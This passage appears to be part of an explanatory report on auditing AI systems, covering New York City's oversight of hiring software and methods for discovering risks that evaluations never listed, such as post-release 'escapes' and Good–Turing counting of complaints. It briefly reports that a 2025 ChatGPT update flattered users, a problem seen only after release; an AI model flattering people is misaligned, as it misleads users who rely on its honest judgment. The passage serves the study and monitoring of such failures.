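It did agree to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including stronger reviews of bias audits and more use of the technology office. It is also better able to do so now that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded its budget, staff and technical capabilities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). A useful first step would be to require a random sample of employers to show which hiring software they use and how. The results would give the city its first estimate of how many employers the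 law covers.

### Risks nobody listed

A firm can estimate its detection rate for every risk on its list and still overlook one that isn't there. The methods differ a lot in whether they can reveal such a risk:

| Method | Can it reveal a risk nobody listed? |
|---|---|
| Escapes | Yes, if people read complaints and records without a fixed checklist |
| Planted faults | No, since someone has to think of a fault in order to plant it |
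| Two searches | Yes, if at least one team decides for itself what to look for |
| Random trials | Only if graders can report problems that the scoring rules leave out |
| Recount | It can reveal a missing system or group of users, but not what is wrong there |

Escapes, the problems found only after release, are the most dependable source of evidence about what evaluations missed, because users do things that no tester planned. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and the flattery in its April 2025 ChatGPT update became clear only once the update was in general use. Rao and colleagues list tracking unforeseen outputs as one of the main purposes of monitoring, but they say validated monitoring methods are still at an early stage. Software that sorts conversations into known categories will misclassify or ignore a new kind of problem, so someone has to read a random sample with no categories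 in mind.

To estimate how much is still unlisted, staff sort complaints by the kind of problem they describe and count the kinds that appear only once. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed this method. If 20 out of 1,000 complaints are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next complaint describes a new kind of problem is about 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%. If the figure stays at 2% as more complaints come in, the firm's list of risks is still far from complete.

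The estimate holds only while the system and its users stay roughly the same, so the firm has to start counting again after a major update. It also covers only problems that people notice and report. A job applicant who never learns that software rejected her won't complain about it, so the firm has to check the decisions themselves to find faults of that kind.
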